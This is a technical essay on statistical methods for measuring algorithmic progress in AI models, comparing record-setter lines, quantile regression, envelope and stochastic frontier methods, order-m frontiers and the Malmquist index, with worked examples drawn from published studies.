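A model can set a record in a dataset only if someone has estimated its compute. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google often don't publish enough information for a reliable estimate, so some true record-setters are missing.

OpenAI's o1 is probably an example. It came out before Grok 3, and Scher thinks it would have been the first model at Grok 3's level if its compute were known. It also plausibly used less compute. If so, Grok 3 would never have been a record-setter, and the line at level 45 would start lower and fall less steeply. About a week after Grok 3, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less estimated compute. Algorithms didn't improve by an order of magnitude in that week, as Scher points out, so most of the fall in compute reflects Grok 3's inefficiency.

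A missing model can also make measured progress too slow. If a company releases a small, efficient model late in the series and nobody can estimate its compute, the recorded minimum stays too high and the line is too shallow. Shah expected this to be the usual effect of missing models, apart from cases like Grok 3.

Researchers can't safely fill in missing compute figures by estimating them from models' test scores. Epoch AI sometimes makes such estimates by finding how much compute similar models needed for the same scores. For leading language models from 2024, it used comparison models that were about as efficient as Llama 3 or better. A model whose compute is estimated this way will look about as efficient as the comparison models, even if its developer used far less compute. Epoch AI therefore labels these estimates in its database and advises researchers to leave them out when studying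 how test scores relate to compute.

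## Quantile regression near the frontier

Quantile regression can fit a line anywhere between a least-squares line, which follows the average model, and a record series, which follows the single best one. For example, it can fit a line with 10% of the models below it. It uses every model in the dataset, but the line can still run close to the best ones. With enough models, one wrong compute figure can't move the line far.

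### The pinball loss

Instead of squaring each miss, quantile regression uses the pinball loss, which charges different prices for misses in the two directions. If τ is the chosen quantile (0.1 for a 10% line), y is the observed value and q is the line's value, then

loss = τ × (y − q) when the observation is above the line

loss = (1 − τ) × (q − y) when it is below

Quantile regression minimises an asymmetrically weighted sum of absolute errors (Koenker and Hallock, *Quantile Regression*, 2001). Koenker and Bassett introduced the method in 1978.

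Year 1 of the twelve-model example has three models, with base-10 logarithms of compute of 24.0, 24.6 and 25.2. The table gives the total loss when q is set to each of these values.

| Value chosen | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.0 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 1.62 |
| 24.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 25.2 | 1.62 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

With τ at 0.1, the lowest value minimizes the loss, because the loss penalizes a model below the line nine times as much as one equally far above it. With τ at 0.5, the loss penalizes both directions equally, so the median minimizes it. With τ at 0.9, the highest value minimizes it.

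To see why this works in general, suppose we fit a line to ten models with a τ of 0.2. Raising the line slightly reduces the penalty for each model above it by 0.2 per unit of movement and increases the penalty for each model below it by 0.8. With one model below and nine above, the total reduction (1.8) exceeds the increase (0.8), so the line should keep rising. With two below and eight above, the reduction and the increase are both 1.6, so the line stops with 20% of the models below it.

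This balance depends only on the number of models on each side of the line. An extremely wasteful model therefore affects the line no more than a slightly wasteful one, whereas least squares would give it more influence.

### Which end is the frontier?

The frontier is a low quantile if the best models have the lowest values of the outcome, as with error rate or the compute needed for a given performance, and a high quantile if they have the highest values, as with performance at a given amount of compute.

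Swapping the axes also changes which models are compared. A 10% line for compute is relative to models with the same score, while a 90% line for score is relative to models with the same compute, so the two lines needn't coincide. When score is the outcome, the yearly compute saving depends on the slopes for both compute and time, and both can differ between quantiles.

### Three slopes from twelve models

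All twelve models in the example have the same capability, so compute is the outcome and the frontier is at the bottom.

| Line | Year 1 | Year 4 | Fall in orders of magnitude a year | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.0 | 22.5 | 0.5 | 3.2× |
| Median | 24.6 | 22.8 | 0.6 | 4.0× |
| 90% | 25.2 | 23.1 | 0.7 | 5.0× |

The 10% line passes through the best model of each year, the median line through the second-best and the 90% line through the third-best. With only three models a year, any quantile below one third would give the same line as the 10% quantile.

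The slopes differ because the spread is shrinking. The gap between the 10% and 90% lines is 1.2 orders of magnitude in Year 1 and 0.6 in Year 4. One equation describes all twelve models:

log(compute) = 24.5 − 0.5 × year + (0.7 − 0.1 × year) × u

Here u is 0 for the best model of each year, 1 for the second and 2 for the third. The part in brackets is the spread. It shrinks by 0.1 a year, so the rate of improvement is 0.1 higher for each step up in u. If the spread widened by 0.1 a year instead, the three rates would be 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and the worst models would improve most slowly.

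Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Kaji (2016) use a more general version of this equation in *Extremal Quantile Regression*. They note that a variable (here, the date) can affect extreme quantiles very differently from central ones.

If the spread between models didn't change over time, the quantile lines would be parallel, and a researcher would get the same rate of improvement from the best, typical or worst models. A study of all published models can therefore check whether its choice of models matters by fitting several quantiles and comparing their slopes.

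### A boundary for open language models

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) fitted high quantiles to data on thousands of language models. They used performance as the outcome because they wanted to know what score a developer can expect to reach with a given compute budget.

Their main source was the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that closed in March 2025. They added about 2,400 open models released between April 2024 and March 2026 and ran them through the same six tests. The entries are post-trained models, which are base models that were trained further, for example to follow instructions. The compute figure covers only the base model's pre-training, so entries built on the same base model share one figure. Between July and September 2024, 113 entries came from Llama-3-8B.

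For each test, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

boundary = y₀ + L × σ(a + b × log₁₀(compute))

σ runs from 0 to 1. The slope b can't be negative, so more compute never lowers the boundary, and y₀ + L can't exceed a perfect score. They set τ at 0.98, which makes a model above the curve cost 49 times as much as one equally far below, and slightly rounded off the corner of the pinball loss to make the fitting easier.

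| Test | Subject | Boundary at 10^24 FLOP | Did the boundary move over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 82.8% | Somewhat, early on |
| BBH | Mixed reasoning | 70.0% | Little |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard mathematics | 53.9% | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Little |
| MUSR | Multi-step reasoning | 53.5% | Little |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge | 56.3% | Little |

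#### Why not fit the maximum?

Zhang and colleagues reject the simpler method of dividing models into bins by compute and fitting a curve through the best score in each bin, mainly because the highest score in a bin, like a compute record, tends to improve just because more models appear. The number of models differs between bins and changes over time, so the curve would reflect publication counts as well as real progress. A quantile of the underlying distribution doesn't change when more models come from that distribution.

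A single outlier can also set the maximum. One model built on Llama-3.2-1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH Level 5. The next-best models from the same base scored 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues don't try to establish why, but they note that other developers usually reproduce a real improvement, while an isolated high score may come from leaked test questions or training aimed at the test.

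Their other two reasons concern what the curve means. First, unlike a curve through the maxima, a 98% boundary can be tested against later data, because it predicts that about 2% of models will score above it. Second, a developer planning a budget needs to know what a competent team can reliably achieve, and the luckiest run doesn't show that.

These are good reasons, but using a 98% quantile only partly solves the problem. A bin needs 50 models before one is expected to lie above the boundary. In smaller bins, the 98% quantile is close to the maximum and shares its weaknesses, though fitting one smooth curve to all the bins helps.

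#### Tests on later models

Zhang and colleagues split the leaderboard into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the other three covering each quarter through March 2025. They fitted the boundary to one period and counted how many models from the next scored above it, using only the range of compute that both periods covered. Across the tests and periods, the share of models below the S-curve differed from the 98% target by an average of 2.2 percentage points. The average difference was 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute and 2.4 for a more flexible curve.

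The error stayed within 2 points on BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR. Too many models from July to September 2024 beat the previous period's boundary on MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval. The largest misses were at medium and high compute.

The additional models gave similar results. The leaderboard's boundaries still sat above nearly all of them, including models built on newer bases such as Qwen3, except on MATH Level 5. On MATH Level 5, the boundary rose mostly at the high-compute end, and models that used less compute showed little sign of improvement.

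The stability of the other four boundaries is weaker evidence than it looks. An error of 2 points in the bad direction means that 4% of new models beat the boundary, twice the expected 2%. In the good direction, the error can't exceed 2 points, because by then every model is below the boundary. The leaderboard periods also share many base models. Llama-3-8B supplied more entries than any other base in all four, so part of the test compares new fine-tuning with old fine-tuning of the same model. The newer bases in the additional data are a better test.

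#### No yearly compute saving

These results can't be converted into a yearly compute saving, because that would require measuring the horizontal distance between the boundary curves for two dates at a fixed score. Zhang and colleagues plot curves for each period but don't report their parameters. The scores in the table come from a single curve per test, fitted without splitting the data by date.

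Reading the distance off the charts would be risky, because a boundary that looks stable in score can still have shifted substantially in compute. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute raises the boundary by 10 percentage points. If the boundary rises by 2 points in a quarter, the compute needed for a given score falls by 0.2 orders of magnitude, which compounds to 6.3× a year. Where the curve is nearly flat, the implied saving could be almost anything.

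Zhang and colleagues do estimate change over time at a fixed model size. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 98% boundary rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the earliest and latest dates in the data, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Newer models of the same size often train on far more text, so these increases don't measure a compute saving either. The extra text may explain why the MMLU-Pro boundary rose so much at fixed size and so little at fixed compute.

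### Average and best performers on ImageNet

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) fitted both an average line and a quantile line to image recognition models in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. Their main analysis relates the error rates of 51 models tested on ImageNet to the computation for a single pass through the network, rather than to training compute.

Performance here is 1 divided by the error rate. In the average fit, compute grows with the 9th power of performance, with a 95% interval from 7 to 13.9. In a fit to the 10% quantile of the error rate, which represents the best performers, compute grows with the 11th power. Halving the error rate therefore takes about 500 times as much compute in the average fit and about 2,000 times as much in the quantile fit.

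The direction of the difference is plausible, since models that already use their compute well have fewer easy improvements left. But the difference could easily be chance, because 11 lies well inside the interval for the average fit, and Thompson and colleagues give no interval for the quantile.

Both exponents describe how performance changes with compute, not with time, so neither is a rate of algorithmic progress. Thompson and colleagues added the year only to the average fit, where three years of progress were worth about ten times the compute, or 2.2× a year. They suspected that this progress might apply more to matching earlier performance than to improving on the best. A quantile fit with a time trend could have tested this, but they don't report one.

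### Few models near the edge

A quantile regression line near the frontier depends on the few models around it. Chernozhukov and colleagues measure how few by dividing the number of models expected beyond the line by the number of coefficients. When this ratio is below about 1, the estimates can be very inaccurate. The usual confidence intervals, which are based on a normal distribution, need a ratio of at least 15 to 20, or 30 to be safer.

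| Data | Models | Expected beyond the line | Coefficients | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve-model example, 10% line | 12 | 1.2 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Thompson and colleagues, 10% line | 51 | 5.1 | 2 | 2.6 |
| MIRI's index level 5, if someone fitted a 10% line | 80 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, July to September 2024, 98% boundary | about 360 | 7 | 4 | 1.8 |

The rule applies only roughly to Zhang and colleagues, because their count includes only base models with at least ten entries and their curve isn't a straight line. Even so, all four ratios are far below 15. To reach 15, a straight 10% line would need 300 models and a straight 2% line 1,500.

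Below it, the usual confidence intervals tend to be too narrow. In the simulations in *Inference for Extremal Conditional Quantile Models* (2009), nominal 90% intervals contained the true value much less than 90% of the time when the data had heavy tails. Ordinary bootstrapping, which researchers have used for trends in all published models, is also unreliable for extreme quantiles, even in large samples. Special versions of the bootstrap for extreme quantiles draw smaller subsamples or simulate the tail.

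Another option is to estimate a less extreme quantile and extrapolate, assuming that the tail has a particular shape. Chernozhukov and colleagues tried this on 1,738 daily returns of Citigroup's stock, estimating how strongly a fall on one day worsened the next for the worst 0.5% of days. The direct estimate was −2.2, and the extrapolated estimate was −4.8. Datasets of AI models are usually much smaller, so the estimated rate at the frontier could easily depend as much on the method.

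### Lines that cross

Researchers usually fit each quantile separately, so the fitted lines can cross. A 10% line above a 20% line makes no sense, because it would put fewer models below the higher line.

Any two straight lines that aren't parallel cross somewhere. According to *Solution to the Non-Monotonicity and Crossing Problems in Quantile Regression* (2021), a crossing is acceptable outside the range of the data, but one inside it means something went wrong. Small datasets make crossings more likely. In the twelve-model example, all three lines meet in Year 7, at 10^21 FLOP. A forecast for Year 8 would show the worst models using less compute than the best ones.

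Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2007), in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing*, trace crossings to estimation error or to an equation with the wrong shape. They fix crossings by sorting the fitted values at each point, so that the lowest value becomes the lowest quantile and so on. They prove that the sorted curves are closer to the true ones. For an efficiency trend, however, sorting bends each line where it crossed another, so the line no longer has a single yearly rate.

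### Weak models move the line

A quantile is defined by a share of the published models, so it depends on how many weak models developers publish. Suppose the developers in the twelve-model example also release some poor runs each year, each using 10^26 FLOP, which is more than any of the original twelve used. The original models stay the same.

| Poor runs added each year | Models a year | The 10% line now follows | Orders of magnitude a year | Yearly factor |
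|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | The best model | 0.5 | 3.2× |
| 8 | 11 | The second-best model | 0.6 | 4.0× |
| 18 | 21 | The third-best model | 0.7 | 5.0× |

The best models improve by 3.2× a year in every row, but adding poor runs to the pool moves the 10% line away from them. With eight extra runs a year, the 10% line gives the same rate that the median gave without them. The rate changes even though developers publish the same number of poor runs every year, because the spread among the original models is shrinking. If the three original lines had been parallel, the extra runs would have raised the 10% line without changing its slope.

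Many poor runs in one year can change the slope in the other direction. Adding up to 11 of them to Year 4 doesn't move the 10% line, but adding 13 abruptly lowers its rate from 0.5 to 0.35 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.2× a year. The median line starts to move with only three.

Weak fine-tunes can hide a shift in the boundary on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where fine-tuned versions of popular models make up much of the data. Suppose 4 of 100 new models beat the old 98% boundary, a sign that the boundary has moved. If 100 weak fine-tunes are also released in the same quarter, the share falls to 2% and the boundary appears stable. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their boundary describes the models they observed, and that selective reporting could shift it.

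## Envelope and stochastic frontier methods

An envelope is a boundary drawn so that every model lies on one side of it. Adding weak models can't move an envelope, though it can move a quantile line. Economists developed envelopes to compare how efficiently banks, hospitals and farms turn inputs into outputs. The same tools work for AI if we treat each model as a producer that turns training compute into performance. A model's inefficiency is then its shortfall from the envelope.

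### The free disposal hull

The free disposal hull needs only one assumption, that a producer can always do worse. If a model scored 50 with 10^24 FLOP, then anyone could score 50 or less with 10^24 FLOP or more. So the best score possible with compute x is at least

frontier(x) = highest score among models that used x or less

The free disposal hull is the lowest non-decreasing step function with no model above it, as Daouia, Florens and Simar (2010) explain in *Frontier estimation and extreme value theory*.

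For the six invented models from Alder to Fir, the hull at the end of Year 2 is a staircase that rises to 50 at Dogwood, 60 at Fir and 70 at Elm. The least compute at which it reaches 50 is the current record for that level. The hull therefore applies the record rule to every level at once and is just as sensitive to errors.

Even with perfect data, the staircase usually lies below the true frontier, because nobody has trained the best possible model at every scale. The gap shrinks slowly as more models appear. If models are about as common near the frontier as elsewhere, halving the gap takes four times as many models, or eight times as many if parameters and training text count as separate inputs. If few developers get close to best practice, the gap shrinks even more slowly.

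### Data envelopment analysis

Data envelopment analysis adds convexity, the assumption that any mixture of two producers is also possible. A factory, for example, could use one process in the morning and another in the afternoon. Alder and Birch can't be combined this way, but performance usually rises smoothly with compute, so a model of intermediate size should perform between the two.

To rate a model, the method looks for the mixture of models that reaches at least the same score with the least compute. The weights λ give each model's share of the mixture:

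minimise θ, subject to

sum of λ × compute ≤ θ × compute of the rated model

sum of λ × score ≥ score of the rated model

sum of λ = 1, with no λ below zero

This is a linear program, which computers solve quickly and exactly. A θ of 0.5 means that half the compute would have been enough. Restricting the weights to 0 or 1 gives the free disposal hull again.

The original version of the method leaves out the rule that the weights sum to 1, which implies constant returns to scale, so doubling the compute would double the score. Adding the rule lets returns vary. The table shows how Cedar, which scored 55 with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, rates against the models available at the end of Year 1.

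| Method | Compute needed for 55 (FLOP) | Cedar used |
|---|---|---|
| Free disposal hull | 4 × 10^24 | 1.5× as much |
| Convex, ordinary compute scale | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.4× as much |
| Convex, logarithmic compute scale | 2 × 10^24 | 3× as much |
| Constant returns | 1.1 × 10^24 | 5.5× as much |

The logarithmic version fits AI best, since capability scores rise roughly with the logarithm of compute. Assuming constant returns makes no sense here, because it would imply that, at the end of Year 2, Elm used 57 times more compute than necessary, although no other model had reached its score.

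Zhou, Zachariah and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Resource-Performance Trade-off of Natural Language Models using Data Envelopment Analysis*, found a similar problem with real models. They compared 14 language models, training the larger ones at three learning rates. The inputs were training time and the logarithm of the number of trainable parameters, and the outputs were speed and the average score on GLUE, a set of language tasks.

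Assuming constant returns to scale, only two very simple models were fully efficient. One used GloVe, which represents each word by a fixed list of numbers, and the other used TF-IDF, which is based on word counts. They scored 0.41 and 0.59 on GLUE. RoBERTa-base had the highest score, 0.83, but an efficiency of 0.50. Assuming variable returns to scale, its efficiency was 1.00, but a poorly chosen learning rate lowered that to 0.65.

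That last difference is a shortfall caused only by tuning. But the study can't measure a rate of progress, because it doesn't use release dates. Its training times also cover only the final training on the GLUE tasks and leave out pre-training, which takes much more compute. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025) applied a variant of the method to the energy, water and carbon footprint of running models, so it doesn't measure training efficiency either.

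Kuosmanen and Johnson (2010) showed that data envelopment analysis is equivalent to a least-squares regression in which the curve must have the right shape and every observation must lie on the same side of it. Errors in the data can therefore pull the curve outwards. When Banker, Gorr and Gadh (1993) compared the method with corrected least squares on simulated data, the results depended critically on measurement error.

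### Corrected least squares

Corrected least squares shifts the average line, without changing its slope, until it touches the best model and all the others lie on one side.

In the twelve-model example with a narrowing shortfall, the average line falls from 10^24.6 FLOP in Year 1 to 10^22.8 in Year 4. The best Year 1 model is the furthest below this line, at 0.6 orders of magnitude, so the corrected line runs from 10^24.0 to 10^22.2. In Year 4, the corrected line is 0.3 orders of magnitude below the best model, which suggests that best practice needed only half the compute that model used.

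The shift doesn't change the slope, so the estimated rate is still 4.0× a year, even though the frontier improves by 3.2× a year. The same correction would leave the halving time in Ho and colleagues' 2024 fit at about eight months. The rate of a corrected line is still a whole-sample estimate, even though the line looks like a frontier estimate on a chart.

Economists often confuse this method with modified least squares, as Parmeter (2021) points out in *Is it MOLS or COLS?*. Modified least squares also leaves the slope unchanged, but it shifts the line by an estimate of the average shortfall instead of all the way to the best model.

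### Separating bad luck from inefficiency

These envelopes treat every gap from the frontier as inefficiency, so a lucky test score or an underestimated compute figure can pass for best practice. Two teams of economists independently proposed a solution in 1977, according to Kumbhakar, Parmeter and Zelenyuk (2018), in *Stochastic Frontier Analysis*. With a date added, their model is

y = f(x, t) + v − u

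Here y is performance, x is the logarithm of compute, t is the release date and f is best practice. The symmetric error v can raise or lower a model's performance, while the shortfall u can't be negative. The shortfall is in units of performance, and dividing it by the slope of performance on x converts it to log compute. If the outcome is the logarithm of compute instead, the shortfall raises it, so the error becomes v + u.

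Nobody can observe v and u separately, but they have different effects on the residuals, the gaps between the models and the average line. The symmetric error v spreads the residuals evenly on both sides of the line. The shortfall u, if it is small for most models and large for a few, gives them a long tail on the inefficient side. The method uses this skewness to estimate how much of the spread is inefficiency.

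To do that, researchers have to assume a shape for each part. They usually assume that v follows a normal distribution and that u follows either a half-normal distribution (the positive half of a bell curve) or an exponential one. With a half-normal u, the probability density of the combined error ε = v − u is

density(ε) = (2/σ) × φ(ε/σ) × Φ(−λε/σ)

φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable, σ² is σ_u² + σ_v², and λ is σ_u/σ_v. The last factor creates the skew. If λ is zero, it equals one half everywhere and an ordinary bell curve remains. Researchers choose the values that make the observed data most likely.

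A simpler method uses only the variance and the third moment of the residuals (the average cubed deviation from their mean). These are enough when u depends on a single parameter, according to *Recent Advances in Causal Analysis of the Stochastic Frontier Model* (2026). But the result depends heavily on the assumed shape of u's distribution. Suppose the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.63 orders of magnitude of compute, about the spread among major developers' models on MMLU-Pro, and a mild skewness of 0.2 towards inefficiency.

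| Assumed shape of the shortfall | Average shortfall (orders of magnitude) | As a factor | Standard deviation of the symmetric error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal | 0.49 | 3.1× | 0.51 |
| Exponential | 0.29 | 2.0× | 0.56 |

Both rows fit these two statistics equally well. The half-normal assumption gives an average shortfall, in logarithms, about 1.7 times as large as the exponential assumption does, whatever the skewness.

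The method can also miss inefficiency entirely. In the twelve-model example, each year's models are evenly spaced, so the residuals have no skew. A standard stochastic frontier model would treat the whole spread as symmetric error, estimate a shortfall of zero and return the least-squares rate of 4.0×. Something similar could happen with real models if most developers follow the same outdated recipe, because their shortfalls would cluster around a typical value instead of near zero.

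*Nonparametric Tests of Tail Behavior in Stochastic Frontier Models* (2020) explains that if the residuals are skewed in the wrong direction, the best-fitting shortfall is zero and the estimated frontier is the least-squares fit. This can easily happen by chance in small datasets. With a true skewness of 0.2, the sample skewness would have the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time with 50 models and about one time in eight with 200.

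Estimates of inefficiency can depend heavily on the method used. In *Assignment at the Frontier* (2025), a standard stochastic frontier model fitted to factory data gave almost the same line as least squares, implying negligible inefficiency. A different method, applied to the same kind of data, put average inefficiency at 0.76 or more. If that figure is in natural logarithms, as is usual, a typical plant produced about half of what it could have.

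A wrong assumption about the shape can also change which producers look efficient. *Technical efficiency and inefficiency* (2019) gives an example in which the estimated rankings might be entirely wrong. One safeguard is to calculate how wrong the assumptions could be before a conclusion fails, as Acerenza and Rosas (2026) do in *Stochastic Frontier meets Breakdown Frontier*. The more error they allow in the assumed shape of u, the less they can allow in that of v.

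### When both parts move

If the average shortfall changes over time, a stochastic frontier model that assumes a fixed distribution for the shortfall, u, will tend to attribute the change to the frontier, f, as a whole-sample estimate does.

Researchers can let the distribution of u depend on the date. Later models may then do better because the frontier has improved or because the shortfall from it has narrowed, and only the changing shape of the residuals can distinguish the two. Suppose typical practice improves by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year and the residuals become less skewed. If an exponential distribution for u implies that the shortfall narrows by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, a half-normal distribution implies about 0.17. The frontier then improves by 3.2× a year under the exponential assumption and 2.7× under the half-normal.

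The opposite mistake is also possible. *Estimating Stochastic Production Frontiers* (2015) modeled firms from 2007 to 2010 on the assumption that the frontier shifted equally for every firm. The firms' inefficiency terms seem to include part of a decline in the frontier.

A literature search found no stochastic frontier estimate of algorithmic progress in AI. The closest work is *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024), which predicts benchmark scores for 30 families of language models. It borrows an equation from stochastic frontier analysis:

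skill = family efficiency + b₁ log N + b₂ log D + b₃ (log N × log D)

N and D are again parameters and training tokens. For a given skill, all families have the same b coefficients, but each has its own efficiency, which covers data quality, later training and anything else that distinguishes the family. The equation has no one-sided shortfall and no time trend, so it can show that one family is more efficient than another, but not how far either is from best practice or how fast best practice improves.

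### Partial frontiers

A partial frontier is less sensitive to extreme models than a full envelope because it lets some models lie beyond it. An order-m frontier uses the expected best of m models drawn at random instead of the best of all models. When the outcome is compute, the frontier is the expected lowest compute among m random draws from the models that reach a given score.

In the twelve-model example, drawing from each year's three models with replacement gives these rates:

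| Number of draws (m) | Orders of magnitude a year | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 4.0× |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.6× |
| 5 | 0.51 | 3.3× |
| Very large | 0.50 | 3.2× |

The number of draws, m, determines how close the estimate is to typical or best practice. The estimate ranges from the average when m is one to the record when m is very large.

Order-m frontiers are particularly useful for AI because they remove most of the drift caused by a growing field. The lowest compute figure tends to fall as more models appear, even without progress, but the expected lowest figure among ten randomly drawn models doesn't depend much on whether developers published 40 models that year or 400. Errors still affect the result, since the best of the ten is likely to have an error in its favour.

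An order-alpha frontier uses a percentage instead of a number of draws. To estimate frontier performance at compute x, it takes all models that used x or less and finds the score that a share α of them don't exceed. Quantile regression compares models with the same compute, whereas order-alpha also includes models that used less.

Suppose a dataset has ten models at each of 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and larger models always score higher. The 50% order-alpha frontier at 10^25 FLOP is the median score of all 30 models, which is typical of a 10^24 model, so it lies below every 10^25 model. A true median for the 10^25 models would have five of them on each side.

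Dai, Kuosmanen and Zhou (2022), in *Partial frontiers are not quantiles*, used simulated producers to test the difference between partial frontiers and quantiles. For each setting, they generated 1,000 datasets and checked whether the frontiers divided the data in the intended proportions. With 1,000 producers and one input, the 10% order-alpha frontier failed this check in every dataset. Frontiers above 50% never failed, and researchers usually want high frontiers when performance is the outcome.

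High frontiers could pass the check and still be inaccurate. In one setting, where best-practice output ran from 1 to about 6, the 90% order-alpha frontier was too low by about 1.0 on average, and increasing the sample from 50 to 1,000 producers didn't help. A quantile regression that assumed only that output never falls as input rises was too low by 0.28 with 50 producers and by 0.03 with 1,000. The order-alpha frontier sometimes fell as input rose, which a frontier should not do.

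The comparison with smaller models can also distort an efficiency trend. If developers start publishing many more small models, the order-alpha frontier at high compute falls, even if models of every size perform as well as before.

### Splitting progress into frontier shift and catch-up

The Malmquist index divides a producer's improvement into two parts. Frontier shift is how far best practice moved, and catch-up is how much closer the producer came to it:

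total improvement = frontier shift × catch-up

A catch-up factor below 1 means the producer fell further behind. In the twelve-model example, the changes from Year 1 to Year 4 are as follows, with orders of magnitude in brackets.

| Model | Total improvement | Frontier shift | Catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 32× (1.5) | 32× (1.5) | 1× (0) |
| Middle | 63× (1.8) | 32× (1.5) | 2× (0.3) |
| Worst | 126× (2.1) | 32× (1.5) | 4× (0.6) |

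The middle model used four times as much compute as best practice in Year 1 and twice as much in Year 4, so its catch-up factor is 2. It is also the average model in each year, so the whole-sample rate splits in the same proportions.

All twelve models have the same capability, so they face the same frontier shift. With real models, the frontier may move further at some capability levels than at others. The usual calculation therefore measures the producer's change against both the old and new frontiers and takes the geometric mean, as *Operational Research* (2023) describes. Economists normally follow the same firm over time, but a trained model doesn't persist as a firm does, so a study of AI would have to follow developers or compare the average model of each period.

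The split between frontier shift and catch-up is only as reliable as the estimated frontier. Underestimating the compute of the best Year 4 model by a factor of two would leave the middle model's total improvement at 1.8 orders of magnitude but make all of it look like frontier shift.

Du (2026) calculated a Malmquist index for language models in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, with the price of using a model as the input and a quality score as the output.

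| Period | Total improvement | Frontier shift | Catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 to early 2024 | 2.13× | 2.91× | 0.73× |
| Early to late 2024 | 4.11× | 4.13× | 0.99× |
| Late 2024 to late 2025 | 1.04× | 1.00× | 1.04× |

Du concludes that frontier shift was the main driver in every period, but the frontier didn't move in the last period. In the first period, it advanced nearly threefold while other models fell further behind.

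The frontier in this kind of analysis can depend on very few models. Du's analysis of 318 models, using a snapshot from March 2026, assumes constant returns to scale. With one input and one output, this makes the frontier a straight line through whichever model offers the most quality per dollar. Two models from Liquid, priced at one cent per million tokens, set the frontier, and the average efficiency was 0.087. Allowing variable returns changed the ranking, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two versions.

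Prices also depend on hardware, competition and profit margins, so none of these figures is a rate of algorithmic progress. Du attributes the low scores of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to premium pricing rather than worse technology.

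## How far the choice of models changes the estimated rate

The estimates of 3× a year from all published models and 60× a year from record-setting models come from two studies that also cover different years, measure performance differently and include different kinds of training. Comparing estimates from a single dataset therefore gives a better idea of how much the choice of models matters, and the 2025 work on capability scores contains the most such estimates.

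### The same data, from 2.7× to 20× a year

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues measured the slope k, the effect of compute on a model's capability score, within model families. Only Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families had enough data, with four models each. The average slope was 0.168 per unit of ln(compute).

They then subtracted 0.168 × ln(compute) from each model's capability to get b, the model's algorithmic quality. If a model matches another's capability using a tenth of the compute, its b is higher by 0.168 × ln(10), or 0.39.

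Among the models that were the most capable at release, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

e^(0.297/0.168) = e^1.77 ≈ 5.9

or about 6×. The capability of the leading models rose by 0.55 a year in total, so growth in compute has to explain the other 0.25. That would take about 4.5× more compute each year, which is close to the actual growth for frontier models, so the split is at least plausible.

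Ho and colleagues also followed the models that set records for algorithmic quality (the highest b at release) instead of capability, and found a rate of about 9× a year. Some difference from the rate for capability records makes sense, because a developer can build the most capable model by using a lot of compute with ordinary methods. But selecting models for high b also tends to select those with favourable errors, since an underestimated compute figure or lucky test scores raise b directly.

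The difference between 6× and 9× is small compared with the effect of k. The next table shows the results when k comes from one family at a time, with 95% intervals in brackets. The rise in b is for the most capable models.

| Family | k | Yearly rise in b | Rate among the most capable models | Rate among the models with the highest b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2–10) | 8× (6–10) |
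| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1–10) | 4× (3–6) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7–50) | 30× (20–40) |

Switching from one frontier to the other within a family multiplies the rate by at most 1.6, while switching families multiplies it by 5 on one frontier and 7.5 on the other. A low k raises the rate in two ways, because it attributes more of the rise in capability to b and then divides that rise by a smaller number. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 slope and can't explain it, but had no strong reason to leave it out.

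They also ran an ordinary least-squares regression of capability on compute and release date. It gave a rate of 20× a year, with a 95% interval of 7× to 40×, although one might expect a whole-sample estimate to be lower than a frontier estimate.

| Models used to measure progress | Source of k | k | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most capable at release | Model families | 0.168 | 6× |
| Highest b at release | Model families | 0.168 | 9× |
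| Most capable at release | One line through all models | 0.22 | 2.7× |
| Highest b at release | One line through all models | 0.22 | 3.5× |
| All models | Regression that also includes the date | about 0.12 | 20× |

The study doesn't give k for the last row, but a yearly rise of 0.37 and a rate of 20× imply a value of about 0.12. A line fitted without the date overestimates the effect of compute, while one that includes the date may underestimate it.

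With k at 0.168, the whole-sample regression would give about 9× a year if compute didn't grow across the sample, and about 6× if it grew fivefold a year. This is the same range as the two frontier estimates, so most of the apparent difference between the frontier and the whole sample in this dataset comes from the value of k.

### Reading the rate off similar models

Another way to avoid the problem with k is to compare models of similar capability directly. Ho and colleagues did this in an appendix to the 2025 study. They fitted lines to record-setting models within capability ranges 0.3 units wide and required at least three such models for each line.

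Ten ranges qualified, with 6 to 12 models in each. The rates ran from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of 10×. The two highest, 400× and 300×, came from overlapping ranges, which probably share models. The geometric mean of all ten is about 15×, so the way of averaging matters here, as it did for the 16× and 57× in MIRI's analysis.

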